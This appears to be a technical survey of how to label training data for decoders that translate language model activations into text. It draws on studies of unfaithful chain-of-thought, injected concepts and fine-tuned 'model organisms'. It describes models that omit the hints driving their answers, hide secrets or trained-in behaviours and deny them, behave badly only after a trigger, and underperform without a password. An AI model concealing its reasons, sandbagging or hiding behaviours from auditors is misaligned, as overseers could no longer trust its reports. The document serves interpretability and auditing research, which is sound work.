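Comparing runs with and without the suggestion does give a correct label, and *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) shows how to collect such examples. The researchers took questions that a model had answered wrongly and added the sentence quoted above, with the correct option filled in. They kept a case only if the model then answered correctly and its reasoning didn't mention the suggestion. Only three cases failed the second condition. They also removed the suggestion from the text before recording activations, so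 their classifiers couldn't simply detect its words.

To train a decoder, a researcher could select examples the same way but leave the suggestion in the target's prompt and withhold the activations on the suggestion's words. The activations on the reasoning might still reflect the suggestion's influence. These examples would be conflict cases, where the label follows what the target did regardless of what it wrote about its reasons.

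In the worked case, the argument about density might still have helped decide the answer, even if the suggestion prompted it. The commentary label would then be incomplete rather than false. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) measured how much of a hint's effect passes through the written reasoning. When the hint was attributed to a professor, reasoning that never mentioned it still influenced the prediction, partly by making the other options less likely. When the question's metadata revealed the answer, the reasoning looked more like a justification after the fact.

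This is a good argument against treating every unmentioned hint as proof that the reasoning is irrelevant. It is a weaker defense of the labels, because they leave out what an auditor would want to know. Even when the model mentions a hint, the rest of its commentary may be unreliable. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) points out that a high rate of mentions doesn't show that the other steps affected the answer, or that the model mentioned every important factor.

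In at least one case, researchers found the omitted factor in the activations. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number after a system prompt containing a formula that rewarded even numbers. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Their decoder, trained by reconstruction instead of on labels, did describe the reward. When they changed the activation on one token of the formula so that "reward" became "penalty", the model gave odd numbers more often. If they had trained a decoder on the model's explanations, none of its labels would have mentioned the reward.

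### How often chains of thought omit what drove the answer

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) measured omissions in twelve open-weight reasoning models. The models answered 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with each of six kinds of hint towards a wrong answer. Young counted a hint as influential if the model switched to the hinted option, which happened 10,276 times. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the chain of thought acknowledged relying on the hint.

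On average the models mentioned the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. It depended little on model size but heavily on the kind of hint and the method of judging. A second method first searched for key phrases and passed the unclear cases to three judge models.

| Hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to the second method |
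|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata contains the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained the answer without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The gap in the professor row probably arises because a model can mention the professor and still present its conclusion as independent. The phrase search counted the mention, while Claude Sonnet 4 had to judge whether the reasoning depended on the hint. An annotator writing labels has to make the same judgment. If the chain of thought mentions the professor once and then argues at length from chemistry, the annotator will probably write a label about chemistry.

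Acknowledgement rates from different studies are hard to compare. Young measured a rate of 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, but cites an earlier evaluation that found 39% for DeepSeek-R1 and 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Possible reasons for the gap include more explicit hints, an updated model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. Some switches to the hinted option may also have been coincidental, since any change to a prompt can change an answer.

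Omissions seem to depend on the model and the type of hint. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models name the cues that influenced them significantly more often than other models do. *Unspoken Hints* (2025) found that models often use a plainly stated answer without mentioning it but are more likely to mention a hint written as an equation, perhaps because they have to work through it. Young also cites a logic-puzzle experiment in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

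All these rates come from tests with artificial hints, and Young's cover only openly available models. Ordinary mathematics problems, like those used for much of Bauer and colleagues' dataset, probably contain far fewer hidden influences. Most commentary labels may therefore be correct, but training on correct labels doesn't teach a decoder to depart from the target's account.

The final reply is a worse source of labels than the chain of thought. A keyword search found hints acknowledged in about 87.5% of the chains of thought in Young's data, but in only 28.6% of the replies that users see. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. The search is crude, but a gap this large means that labels taken from replies alone would omit much more than labels taken from chains of thought.

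### Testimony as a label source

No published study appears to train an activation-to-text decoder directly on a target model's answers to questions about itself. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* comes closest, but its labels are about the user, and it doesn't train a decoder that writes text. This gap is unsurprising, since such a decoder would be obviously circular.

Researchers have instead studied how far a model's self-reports can be trusted. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes a test in which experimenters insert a sentence into the model's private reasoning, such as an instruction to avoid naming Einstein because pseudo-scientific groups have misused his name. They then check whether the model discloses this influence. Because they chose the reason, they know what an honest answer should contain.

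Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give two reasons for preferring a decoder to a follow-up question to find out whether a model suspects it is being tested. The model may not answer honestly. It may also re-examine the conversation and reach a new conclusion, in which case even an honest answer would be a misleading label for the earlier activations.

Decoders are also language models, and their reports about themselves have been no more reliable. Torrielli and colleagues prompted four decoders to name the secret word a target model was hiding and then rate their confidence from 0 to 100. The ratings were almost always high. One decoder gave "100" nearly every time, and another gave higher ratings on average when its answer was wrong.

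The decoders' behaviour was much more informative than the confidence they stated. Torrielli and colleagues asked each question twenty times and measured confidence as the share of answers that agreed. For the Qwen3-8B decoder, this measure separated correct from wrong answers with an AUC of 0.83, while the decoder's stated confidence was close to chance at 0.52.

### Labels from readings that agree

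Bauer and colleagues propose using such agreement to create labels. A natural language autoencoder, the kind of decoder that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained, would describe the same activation many times. The researchers would then turn the topics that recur across the descriptions into questions and answers for training another decoder. This would avoid both the target's commentary and an annotator's guesses about what the activations contain.

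Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found some evidence for this idea. When they compared descriptions of neighbouring tokens, claims that recurred were more often true. However, they could check this only for claims about the input text, and they compared descriptions of different activations rather than repeated descriptions of the same one. It is unknown whether recurring claims about a model's goals or beliefs are also more reliable.

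The proposal is still circular, because consensus labels train the decoder to agree with an earlier decoder, whereas testimony labels train it to agree with the target. If the earlier decoder tends to mention something regardless of what the activation contains, that tendency will recur across its readings and pass into the labels. Since these decoders usually start as copies of the target, they may have inherited some of these tendencies from it.

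Suppose a claim becomes a label if it appears in at least eight of ten independent readings. A true claim that the decoder makes in half of its readings would become a label only 5% of the time, while a false claim that the decoder makes out of habit in 90% of its readings would become one 93% of the time. The filter therefore favours habitual claims over true ones that the decoder makes less consistently.

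Torrielli and colleagues' experiments show that any such threshold can discard useful information. In some cases, none of the 20 answers named the secret word. When the researchers instead had the decoder score a list of 20 candidate words, it ranked the right word first in about a quarter of these cases. In its free answers, it had often written a generic word such as "secret" or "password", in many cases apparently copied from the question. The share of agreeing answers also depends on the sampling temperature, which controls how varied the answers are. Lowering it increases agreement without adding any evidence.

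A consensus can also inherit a blind spot from the decoders. Bersia and Gaintseva found that decoders trained on a model that was hiding a word failed to name it. Readings from such decoders would all omit the word, so the next decoder would get no label that mentions it.

Training by reconstruction doesn't guarantee that the readings are true. The post *How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes a decoder that started from deliberately false descriptions. After training, 99.3% of its claims were still implausible, yet activations could be reconstructed from its descriptions almost as accurately as from those of a normally trained decoder. The experiment did not test whether repeated readings agreed, but if the false claims were consistent across readings, a consensus filter would keep them.

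Researchers could reduce this circularity by comparing the decoder's readings of different activations. If a claim appears just as often when the decoder receives activations from an unrelated text, the decoder probably makes it by default, and they could discard it. Bauer and colleagues used a similar swap test when they rewarded their decoder for good answers. This test can't detect a false claim that the decoder makes only for certain activations, such as attributing a kind motive to the target whenever it is polite, so researchers would need conflict cases to detect those.

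## Labels from measurements inside the model

Comparing a target's answers with and without a hint is one way to get labels by experiment. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li and colleagues got training labels from three kinds of experiment, which tested what activates a feature inside the target, what replacing an activation changes, and what removing part of the input changes. The trained model, which they call an explainer, reads an activation for the first two kinds of label but only text for the third.

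### What activates a feature

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. Li and colleagues took features from a public set for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, which has about 131,000 for each layer. How strongly a feature $\mathbf{v}$ is active on token $t$ of a text $x$ is the dot product of the feature with the activation there:

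$$a_v(x,t) = \langle \mathbf{h}_t(x), \mathbf{v} \rangle$$

A good description $E$ should let a reader predict these numbers. A separate language model, the simulator, reads the text and the description and predicts a value $\hat{a}(x,t,E)$ for each token. The ideal label is the description whose predictions correlate best with the measured values, averaged over many texts:

$$T_{\text{feat}}(\mathbf{v}) = \arg\max_{E}\; \mathbb{E}_x\left[\text{corr}_t\big(a_v(x,t),\, \hat{a}(x,t,E)\big)\right]$$

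Suppose a feature is active on "Paris" and "Rome" in "She flew from Paris to Rome". The description "city names" predicts both activations, while "words about France" predicts only the one on "Paris".

Li and colleagues used existing feature descriptions from Neuronpedia, a public collection, as training labels. A language model had written each description from texts on which the feature was active. The labels therefore depend on both the measurement, which selects the texts, and the annotating model's judgment of what those texts have in common.

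When Li and colleagues examined 100 explainer outputs that had received the lowest possible score, they traced 43.5% of the cases to vague or wrong labels and only about 27% to unexplained mistakes by the explainer. For example, one feature was active on phrases such as "rather than", and the explainer correctly described it as marking comparisons and contrasts, but its label described technical terms about computation. Overall, the explainer's descriptions predicted feature activity slightly better than the official labels did, with a correlation of 0.451 compared with 0.433.

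Training can evidently average out such scattered errors, but not a consistent bias in the annotating model. Even a correct description of the texts that activate a feature doesn't show how the feature affects the target model's output.

Karvonen and colleagues also tried feature descriptions as training data for their activation oracles. They trained sparse autoencoders on three layers of Qwen3-8B, generated descriptions automatically and kept about 45,000 that passed a quality test, for roughly $1,000. From each description they made four yes/no questions, such as "Is this feature related to stadiums?", which gave 180,000 examples. In another dataset the decoder had to predict the five text passages that activated a feature most strongly.

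The decoders became much better at describing features, though no better than the automatic method that had produced the labels. They improved modestly on some classification tasks but minimally on the auditing tests, where some scores fell slightly. The team left this data out of the final mixture. The gains may have been small because the decoder trained on one feature at a time, whereas an ordinary activation in these models combines about 80 features. That can't be the whole explanation, because Li and colleagues' explainer also beat the untrained SelfIE method on whole activations, with a correlation of 0.497 compared with 0.433. It may also be that knowing which texts activate a direction doesn't help much in finding a secret.

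### What changes after an intervention

Replacing activations, or activation patching, gives labels about cause and effect. Li and colleagues ran the target on a prompt such as "Paris is the capital of", with a short list of possible answers, and recorded that it chose France. They then ran it on "Rome is the capital of" and copied activations from one token of that run into the first run. In symbols, the label compares

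$$\mathcal{M}(x) \quad \text{with} \quad \mathcal{M}\big(x;\; \mathbf{h}_{\ell,t}(x) \leftarrow \mathbf{h}_{\ell,t}(x')\big)$$

where $\mathcal{M}$ is the target, $x$ is the Paris prompt, $x'$ is the Rome prompt, and the arrow means that the activation at layer $\ell$ and token $t$ of the Rome run replaces its counterpart. A single replacement seldom changes the answer, so the team worked on a quarter of the layers at a time. They averaged the Rome activations over those layers and inserted the average into each of them.

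If the target now answers Italy, the label is "the most likely output would change to Italy". Otherwise, the label is that the output would remain unchanged. The explainer receives the prompt, the token, the layers and the inserted activation, and must predict the outcome. Most replacements still have no effect, so Li and colleagues balanced the dataset to prevent an explainer from scoring well by always predicting "unchanged".

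The input-removal task uses multiple-choice questions, each followed by a hint that may be wrong, such as "Hint: The answer is B". The target's answers are recorded with and without the hint. The explainer is given the question and the hint and must predict whether removing the hint would change the answer and, if so, to what.

These labels differ sharply from the model's own reports. The researchers chose a hint that changed Qwen3-8B's answer about half the time, but before training, the model predicted a change in only 8.6% of cases. It named the resulting answer correctly in 96.4% of cases where the answer would have stayed the same, but in only 10.3% of cases where it would have changed. A decoder trained on those replies would have learned that hints rarely change the answer. The measured labels include thousands of cases that conflict with the model's reports, and collecting them did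 not require training a model to deceive.

They also record only the target's most likely answer, so they miss changes in probability that leave that answer the same. Suppose a hint raises the probability of B from 10% to 45% while A stays ahead at 50%. The label would be that removing the hint changes nothing, even though the hint nearly made B the most likely answer.

### A model as its own explainer

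Li and colleagues used the same labels to train a copy of the target model and a different model. They expected the copy to do better, which they call the privileged access hypothesis.

| Task and measure | Target | Copy of the target | Different model | Untrained copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature descriptions, judge's score out of 100 | Llama 3.1 | 76.2 | 70.3 | 40.1 |
| Activation replacement, exact match | Qwen3 | 64.0% | 54.1% | 5.0% |
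| Activation replacement, exact match | Llama 3.1 | 48.6% | 41.7% | 3.2% |
| Input removal, exact match | Qwen3 | 83.4% | 58.1% | 8.9% |
| Input removal, exact match | Llama 3.1 | 63.8% | 56.7% | 8.1% |

All the models here have about 8 billion parameters. When the target is Llama 3.1, the different model is Qwen3, and vice versa. An exact match requires the explainer to predict both whether the answer changes and what it becomes.

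The copy won every comparison, but it may not have done so by reading activations. The input-removal task gives it no activations to read. For activation replacement, Li and colleagues also trained a version of the copy that never received the inserted activation, and its score fell only from 64.0% to 59.9%. That version still beat the Llama explainer, which did receive the activation. With Llama as the target, the copy without activations again scored higher (45.2%) than the Qwen explainer with them (41.7%).

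Most of the copy's lead on these tasks therefore probably comes from its similarity to the target. It can predict the target's answers because it would tend to give the same answers itself. This kind of accuracy is unsuited to an audit in which the target has changed and the copy has not.

Feature descriptions give better evidence that a copy reads activations well, because the explainer receives a vector without the text it came from. On whole activations, descriptions from the Llama 3.1 copy correlated with the measured activity at 0.497, compared with 0.211 for those from the Qwen explainer. The copy also needed far fewer examples. With 0.8% of the training features, it reached 71% to 89% of its final scores on four measures, while Qwen reached 24% to 66% of its final scores, which were lower.

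Using a larger model didn't make up for its unfamiliarity with the activations. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 has longer activation vectors, so it needed an extra matrix to convert the smaller model's activations into its own format. It scored only 0.126 on whole activations when training started with a random matrix, and 0.338 when Li and colleagues first trained the matrix to match the two models' activations.

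The decoder doesn't have to be an exact copy, however. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, whose activations are almost the same as Llama 3.1's, described Llama 3.1's features about as well as Llama 3.1 did. In a replication on Google's Gemma 2, the chat version described the original model's features better than the original did (57.1 compared with 43.5). Skill at following instructions seems to have mattered more there than a perfect match.

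Starting a decoder as a copy of the target thus helps it read activations, but the copy may keep the target's habits of description on questions that the measurements don't cover, such as those about motives. A closely related model, such as the target's base model, might be a useful compromise. The base model hasn't been trained to present itself as a helpful assistant, and its activations are fairly similar to those of the chat version. Li and colleagues tested chat models as explainers of base models but not the reverse, so it is unknown how well this would work.

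### When the behaviour changes but the labels don't

A measured label, such as "the answer would change to B", may become false if a developer trains the target further. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) studied whether explanations follow the new behaviour or the old labels. Their models explain themselves from text, so the same weights produce both the answers and the explanations, whereas an activation decoder leaves the target unchanged.

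They measured how Qwen3-8B's answers changed when they removed a cue, then trained the model on these measurements. The training also altered its answers. To limit this, they added a penalty for moving away from the original behaviour:

$$\mathcal{L} = \underbrace{-\log p_{\mathcal{M}}(e \mid q)}_{\text{fit the explanation labels}} + \lambda\, \underbrace{\text{KL}\big(p_{\mathcal{M}_0}(y \mid x)\,\|\,p_{\mathcal{M}}(y \mid x)\big)}_{\text{stay close to the original answers}}$$

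The formula shows the loss for one example of each kind, and training averages this loss over many examples. Here $\mathcal{M}_0$ is the original model, $\mathcal{M}$ is the model being trained, $q$ is a question about the effect of a cue, $e$ is the label from the original model's behaviour, and $y$ is an answer to an ordinary prompt $x$. The KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty.

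Suppose the original model answered A with a hint and B without it, so the label is "would change to B". Suppose also that after training, the model answers B in both cases. If it has only memorised the labels, it will still predict a change, but if its explanations follow its current behaviour, it will predict none.

The explanations mostly followed the model's new behaviour. When the old labels and the new behaviour disagreed, the explanations matched the new behaviour 79% of the time for hints in multiple-choice questions, 82% for a task in which a system prompt could affect moral judgements of people's stories, and 63% for refusals that depend on the user's stated role. Guo and colleagues call this introspective coupling. Without the penalty, behaviour drifted further and the explanations matched the old model better than the new one.

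To test whether the new behaviour was just easier to explain, the team trained a fresh copy of the original model to explain the changed model. The copy got 78.5% right. The changed model got the same score when explaining the original, and a higher score when explaining itself.

The labels didn't have to come from the same model. Llama's measured explanations agreed with Qwen's in only 53% of cases, yet a Qwen model trained entirely on Llama's labels still explained its own behaviour better than it reproduced Llama's explanations, though its accuracy about itself fell from 88% to 69%. In another experiment, the team regenerated the labels at every training step and randomly corrupted a chosen share of them. Coupling appeared when at least 70% of the labels were right and collapsed at 60%. This threshold depends on the learning rate, which the team had raised fivefold for the test. At the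 usual rate, noisy labels did little damage.

Explanations also followed behaviour that the labels had never covered. Guo and colleagues trained the model to give fixed answers to nonsense questions, such as the "microphase label" of an imaginary crystal, without training it to explain those answers. The model then correctly explained how hints affected its answers 90.5% of the time. A second model, with the same explanation training but no nonsense questions, did no better than chance at explaining how hints affected the first model's answers. In more realistic tests, they mixed in ordinary chatbot conversations, warm and flattering replies, web text or blunt refusals, and the explanations again changed with the behaviour.

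The internal evidence supports the same conclusion. When the researchers copied activations between prompts, interventions that shifted the model's answer also shifted its explanation. The correlation was 0.89, compared with 0.53 in the model trained without the penalty and 0.20 in the original model. Training apparently leads the model to reuse the computation behind its answer when explaining it.

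The result is only partly reassuring for decoders. Coupling occurred in a model explaining itself, and the failure on the nonsense questions shows that a similar model doesn't pick up another's new behaviour from the prompt alone. A decoder trained on the original target gets the changed target's activations, which may supply the missing information, but its own weights still encode the original behaviour. If decoders learn to explain by drawing on their own dispositions, as the self-explaining models seem to, a decoder could confidently attribute the original model's behaviour to the changed one.

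The cause of coupling is also unsettled. Guo and colleagues think coupling depends on labels staying close to the model's current behaviour, but higher learning rates produced both more drift and stronger coupling. When they trained a set of extra weights instead of the whole model, coupling appeared only when the set was fairly large.

### Injected concepts

An experimenter can also put a concept into the target and use its name as the label. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a simple method. The researcher prompts the model with "Tell me about dust", records the activation just before the reply, and subtracts the average activation for other words. Adding the resulting vector to the model's activations during an unrelated task injects the concept:

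$$\mathbf{v}_c = \mathbf{h}_c - \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{b \in B}\mathbf{h}_b, \qquad \mathbf{h} \leftarrow \mathbf{h} + \alpha\,\mathbf{v}_c$$

Here $\mathbf{h}_c$ is the activation for the chosen word, $B$ is the set of comparison words, and $\alpha$ is the injection strength. Some models can occasionally name the injected concept without training for the task.

Their answers would make poor labels, however. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces how an injected concept weakens components that otherwise push the model towards a default "No". This mechanism is absent before chat training and appears mainly during training on preferred and rejected replies. *Steering Awareness* (Fonseca Rivera and Africa, 2025) reports that *Latent Introspection* (2026) found signs that open models detect injections but suppress these signs in their final layers. A model may therefore answer "No"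 even when its activations register the injection, but the experimenter's record still gives the right label.

Fonseca Rivera and Africa trained seven models to report injections, with 500 concepts for training and 121 others for testing. In half the training examples, the model had to name the injected concept. In another quarter, the prompt suggested a different concept from the injected one, so a model that relied on the text would answer incorrectly. The rest contained random noise or no injection, which taught the models not to claim a detection every time.

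The best detector, Qwen 2.5 with 32 billion parameters, detected 95.5% of injections of new concepts, up from 7.9% before training, and named 71.2% correctly. None of the models reported an injection when there was none. In extra tests, Gemma 2 named the injected concept 89% of the time when the question mentioned a different concept, but only 70% when the earlier context was about a different concept. Text still interfered with the model's reading of the activation, despite training designed to prevent this.

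A model trained to report whether a vector was injected could learn to answer "Yes" without identifying anything, because the injection itself can bias it toward "Yes". Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026), in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, found that injecting a vector into Llama 3.1 made it more inclined to answer "Yes" to any question, including whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. Across 40 settings, the shift on such questions had a correlation of 0.999 with the shift on "Did you detect an injected thought?"

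Hahami and colleagues therefore injected the vector into one of ten sentences and used the sentence's number as the label. Training raised the average accuracy of the 1-billion-parameter Llama from 9.6%, about chance, to 60.6%. Larger models gained less, and the 8-billion version rose from 16.8% to 28.3%. When trained on random vectors instead of concept vectors, the small model reached only 14.9%. They also report that the skill carried over to judging which of two injections was stronger, but the small model averaged 52.2% on that test, where guessing gives 50%.

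Location tests are also flawed if the model can pass them by just looking for an odd word. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) checked for this by writing the concept's name into the text without injecting anything. The three models it tested rarely picked that position, though they found real injections more often than chance. The study used concepts that had worked well in a preliminary test, so the result may not hold for concepts in general.

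With an injection label, the researcher knows which vector was added but is less certain what it represents. Fonseca Rivera and Africa's results show how narrow the learned skill can be. Their Gemma model detected at least 64% of injections when the concept vectors were computed by a different method but pointed in directions close to the training vectors. When the directions were far apart, detection fell below 10%, even though the vectors were meant to represent the same concepts. Concepts that arise naturally during a conversation may differ at least as much from the injected ones.

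Training Gemma to detect injections also lowered its score on a test of school mathematics from 82.8% to 13.0%. The same kind of training raised the large Qwen model's rate of complying with harmful requests from 1% to 23%, even with nothing injected. Training a separate decoder instead would avoid this damage because the target's weights would stay fixed.

### Experiments nobody ran

Labels from measurements don't rely on the target model's self-reports, but an experimenter still has to choose what to measure. Labels made by removing hints, for example, can teach a decoder about the effects of hints. If a shopping assistant favours one brand, an experimenter could detect this by swapping the brand names in its prompts and comparing the recommendations, but only if they already suspected that brand. Training on many measured influences might teach a decoder to recognise unmeasured ones. Guo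 and colleagues' results leave this open because each of their models learned to explain a single kind of cue.

Even a well-chosen experiment needs behaviour that varies. Qwen refused nearly all harmful requests whatever role the user claimed to have, so the label for almost every such request was that the refusal would remain. Changes from compliance to refusal were so rare in the training data that the model never learned to predict them. Auditors often look for equally rare behaviour. If a target turned hostile once in 100,000 conversations, an experimenter would get almost no positive examples without already knowing how to trigger the hostility.

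## Labels from facts and goals trained into a model

A researcher who needs examples of rare hostility can train a model to be hostile instead of waiting for it to happen. Fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further on a smaller set of examples, can give the model a fact, a habit or perhaps a goal that the researcher chooses. The researcher then uses that choice as the label. Researchers call such models *model organisms*, after the mice and fruit flies that biologists use in experiments.

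When a label comes from a fact or goal trained into the model, the answer doesn't appear in any prompt. Suppose a researcher fine-tunes a model on conversations in which its advice always suits a woman, although nobody mentions the user's gender. "The assistant assumes that the user is a woman" is then a true label, even when the input is only "What should I wear tomorrow?" A decoder can't find this answer by reconstructing the input text. PersonaQA applies the same idea to invented biographies.

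The researcher can also train the model to deny what it has learned. AuditBench, a public test set, contains 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or covert loyalty to a country. Some learned to hide the behaviour by imitating conversations in which the assistant doesn't admit to it. Others were trained to hide it using replies marked as desirable or undesirable, with admissions marked undesirable. The label and the model's self-report then conflict by design, so researchers can produce as many conflict cases as they have the resources to train.

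These labels can train a decoder or test one trained on something else. The two uses support different conclusions, because a decoder trained on hundreds of model organisms may do well by having learned how researchers typically build them, while one that was not trained on any has to rely on skills it learned from other labels.

### Training a model to describe its own fine-tuning

Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, choose each label before training the model it describes. For the label "Harry Potter", they prompt a language model to answer ordinary questions as a Harry Potter fan, then fine-tune a copy of the original model on the answers. They repeat this for thousands of topics, then train a single adapter, a small set of extra weights that they can add to any of the fine-tuned models. With the adapter attached, the model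 should answer the question "What topic have you been trained on?"

$$\mathcal{L}(A) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_{M_i \oplus A}(y_i \mid q_i)$$

Here $M_i$ is one of the $n$ fine-tuned models, $A$ is the adapter, $\oplus$ means adding the adapter's weights to the model, $q_i$ is the question and $y_i$ is the label. Only $A$ changes during training.

This method is closely related to activation decoders but isn't one, because no activations pass from one model to another. The fine-tuned model describes itself, so its answers are a form of self-report. The training labels are not, because the researchers knew each topic before the model existed. Goel and colleagues don't know whether the adapter works mainly from the changed weights or from the activations those weights produce.

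In their first experiment, each model mentions its topic only when the user's message starts with a secret code. Another model mostly failed to guess the topics from the answers to 20 ordinary questions asked without the code. In the second experiment, each model learned from 100 invented news stories based on a single headline, such as one about a dragon boat race in Vancouver. The label is the headline, which the stories never state in one sentence. The table shows a judge model's ratings of the answers, from 1 to 5, for 100 new models of each type built on Qwen3-4B.

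| Adapter trained on | Hidden topics | News headlines |
|---|---|---|
| 4,660 models with hidden topics | 4.76 | 1.25 |
| 8,760 models trained on news stories | 1.22 | 4.22 |
| No adapter | 1.21 | 1.00 |

The adapters handle new topics and new headlines well, but each is almost useless on the other type of fine-tuning. The same pattern holds for Google's Gemma 3. Training on thousands of labels of one type evidently teaches the adapter to give only one kind of answer. Goel and colleagues suspect that more varied training data would help.

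They also tried to train an adapter to report the secret codes, and it got none of 100 right for any of the five models they tested. They think a model can name a hidden topic by activating the behaviour, whereas naming the code would require running a detector in reverse, but they admit that this explanation is partly speculation. An auditor with such an adapter could learn that a model has a hidden habit but not when to expect it.

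### More varied fine-tunes

*Introspection Adapters* extends the method to 682 fine-tuned models in eight categories. They include models that mention tidal pools in any context, models that misbehave only after a trigger, models that play harmful roles, and models that answer mathematics questions correctly only when given a password. The labels are first-person sentences, such as "When asked to fix spelling, I introduce additional errors instead", but they come from what the researchers knew about how they built each model. A second stage of training teaches the adapter to prefer accurate descriptions to invented ones.

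With Qwen3-14B, training an adapter on seven categories instead of one raised its rate of correct answers about new behaviours of the training types from 20.5% to 64.4%. But on AuditBench, whose models differ more from the training set, the rate rose only from 1.9% to 10.0% and stopped improving after five categories.

The larger Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, gave better results. The researchers gave an adapter for it to an auditing agent, a language model that questions the target and then submits ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. At least one guess was right for 59% of the AuditBench models on average, compared with 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best of the tools that read a model's internal states, which included activation oracles. The adapter learned from model organisms and the oracles learned from prompts and texts, so the gap between them could come from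 either the training data or the design.

The researchers also tested nine models that would comply with harmful requests written in cipher. The adapter's training included no ciphers, but a summary of its answers identified the missing refusals in 57.8% of attempts. The summaries never mentioned the cipher, much as Goel and colleagues' adapters found the topic but not the code. The fine-tuned models had learned to produce only replies, and the cipher names had appeared only in user messages.

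False alarms are a serious weakness. On models that have none of the trained behaviours, the adapters tend to report one from their training set. The mix of labels also affects what they report. When the training data included the category of harmless roles, the average rate of correct reports of AuditBench's misaligned behaviours fell from 40.5% to 25.6%. The researchers think the many harmless examples made the adapter less likely to report anything harmful. If so, labels that are all true can still bias a model's description of itself in its own favour.

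A few hundred models are also easy to memorise. Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé (2026), in *WaXup*, trained an adapter on 520 models from the same collection. After 300 training steps it had processed each model about 18 times, its training loss had fallen below 0.01, and its results on AuditBench were at their peak. Further training made them slightly worse. To get more training models without more fine-tuning, they averaged the weights of existing ones:

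$$\tilde{\theta} = \lambda\,\theta_i + (1-\lambda)\,\theta_j$$

Here $\theta_i$ and $\theta_j$ are the weights of two fine-tuned models, and $\lambda$ is a number between 0 and 1. If one model mentions tidal pools and the other always recommends the cheapest house, the averaged model tends to show both behaviors to some degree, and a language model merges the two descriptions into one label.

This raised the share of correct answers on AuditBench by 4.7 percentage points, a relative gain of 31%, so the starting level was about 15%. The gain was 0.36 points for the hardest group, whose models had learned their behaviour from invented documents and then learned not to confess it from marked replies. Averaging recombines behaviours that somebody has already trained, so it can't supply a type missing from the collection.

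Other recent methods use a separate reading model. Boëlle and colleagues describe one called LoRAcles, which converts the weight changes into vectors and injects them into a language model trained to describe them. In *Imprint Reader*, Chen, Lin and Shao (2026) instead attach each weight change to the reading model. They also train this model on unchanged weights and random changes to discourage unsupported claims. On new weight changes, at least one of 100 attempts was correct for 16% of the behaviours and 2% of the facts. These descriptions would be of little use to an auditor, who has no way to tell which attempts are correct.

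### Testing decoders on models that keep secrets

Karvonen and colleagues used model organisms only for testing. They trained their activation oracles on system prompts and texts, without using any fine-tuned models, and then applied the oracles to three types of secret-keeping model built by Cywiński and colleagues (2025).

The first test used 20 versions of Gemma 2 that play a guessing game. Each gives clues to a secret word, such as "moon", without saying it, and the word doesn't appear in its fine-tuning data. The researchers asked both the model and the decoder for the word. The model refused to reveal it, while the decoder named it 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that reads internal states.

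The gender test used the Gemma 2-based models that deny knowing the user's gender. Each target model was asked what gender it had on file for the user, and the decoder had to answer "Male" or "Female" from that model's activations. The decoder was right 97% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing.

In the third test, Llama 3.3 receives an extra instruction in base64, a code that represents text as letters, digits and a few symbols. The model has learned to decode the instruction and follow it without revealing it. The decoder recovered the instruction in 59% of cases, compared with 52% for the best earlier internal method. The prompt contains the secret in coded form, so fine-tuning only taught the model to hide it.

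The earlier methods needed several steps and adjustments for each task, whereas the decoder needed one question. But the best method without access to activations beat the decoder on one of the three tests. In that method, the researcher writes the start of a confession, such as "The secret is", and lets the model continue.

These results resolve part of the doubt about labels from system prompts. A decoder that could only detect traces of a recent instruction should have failed on the secret word and the user's gender, because no prompt contained them. The decoder must therefore learn something more general from labels about prompts and texts, probably how to name a concept that is active in the target, however it got there. In the gender test, a conflict case, the decoder gave the fact rather than the target's denial.

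The secret-word result is weaker than it looks because it depends heavily on which activations the decoder receives. A decoder trained on system-prompt questions alone named the word 4.4% of the time when given the activations of the whole prompt, and 21.6% of the time when given a single activation from the start of the assistant's turn. That improvement is as large as the full decoder's lead over the earlier method. Karvonen and colleagues point out that an auditor who doesn't know the secret word can't search for the best token this way.

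### Testing decoders on misaligned models

The two models that Karvonen and colleagues trained on bad medical advice belong to a set of six, all based on Qwen3-8B or Gemma 2. The other four were trained on risky financial advice or encouragement to take risks in extreme sports. Other researchers had found that training on such advice can make a model misbehave on unrelated questions, for example by expressing a wish to take over the world.

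The test used an innocent prompt that asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist. The team ran it through the original and the fine-tuned model, subtracted one set of activations from the other, and gave the decoder the differences for the first ten tokens. The decoder had never trained on differences. When asked to describe "what is happening in this text", it might mention financial risk, which was not in the prompt. A GPT-5 agent read ten such descriptions, could also question both models, and then guessed what the fine-tuning had been about.

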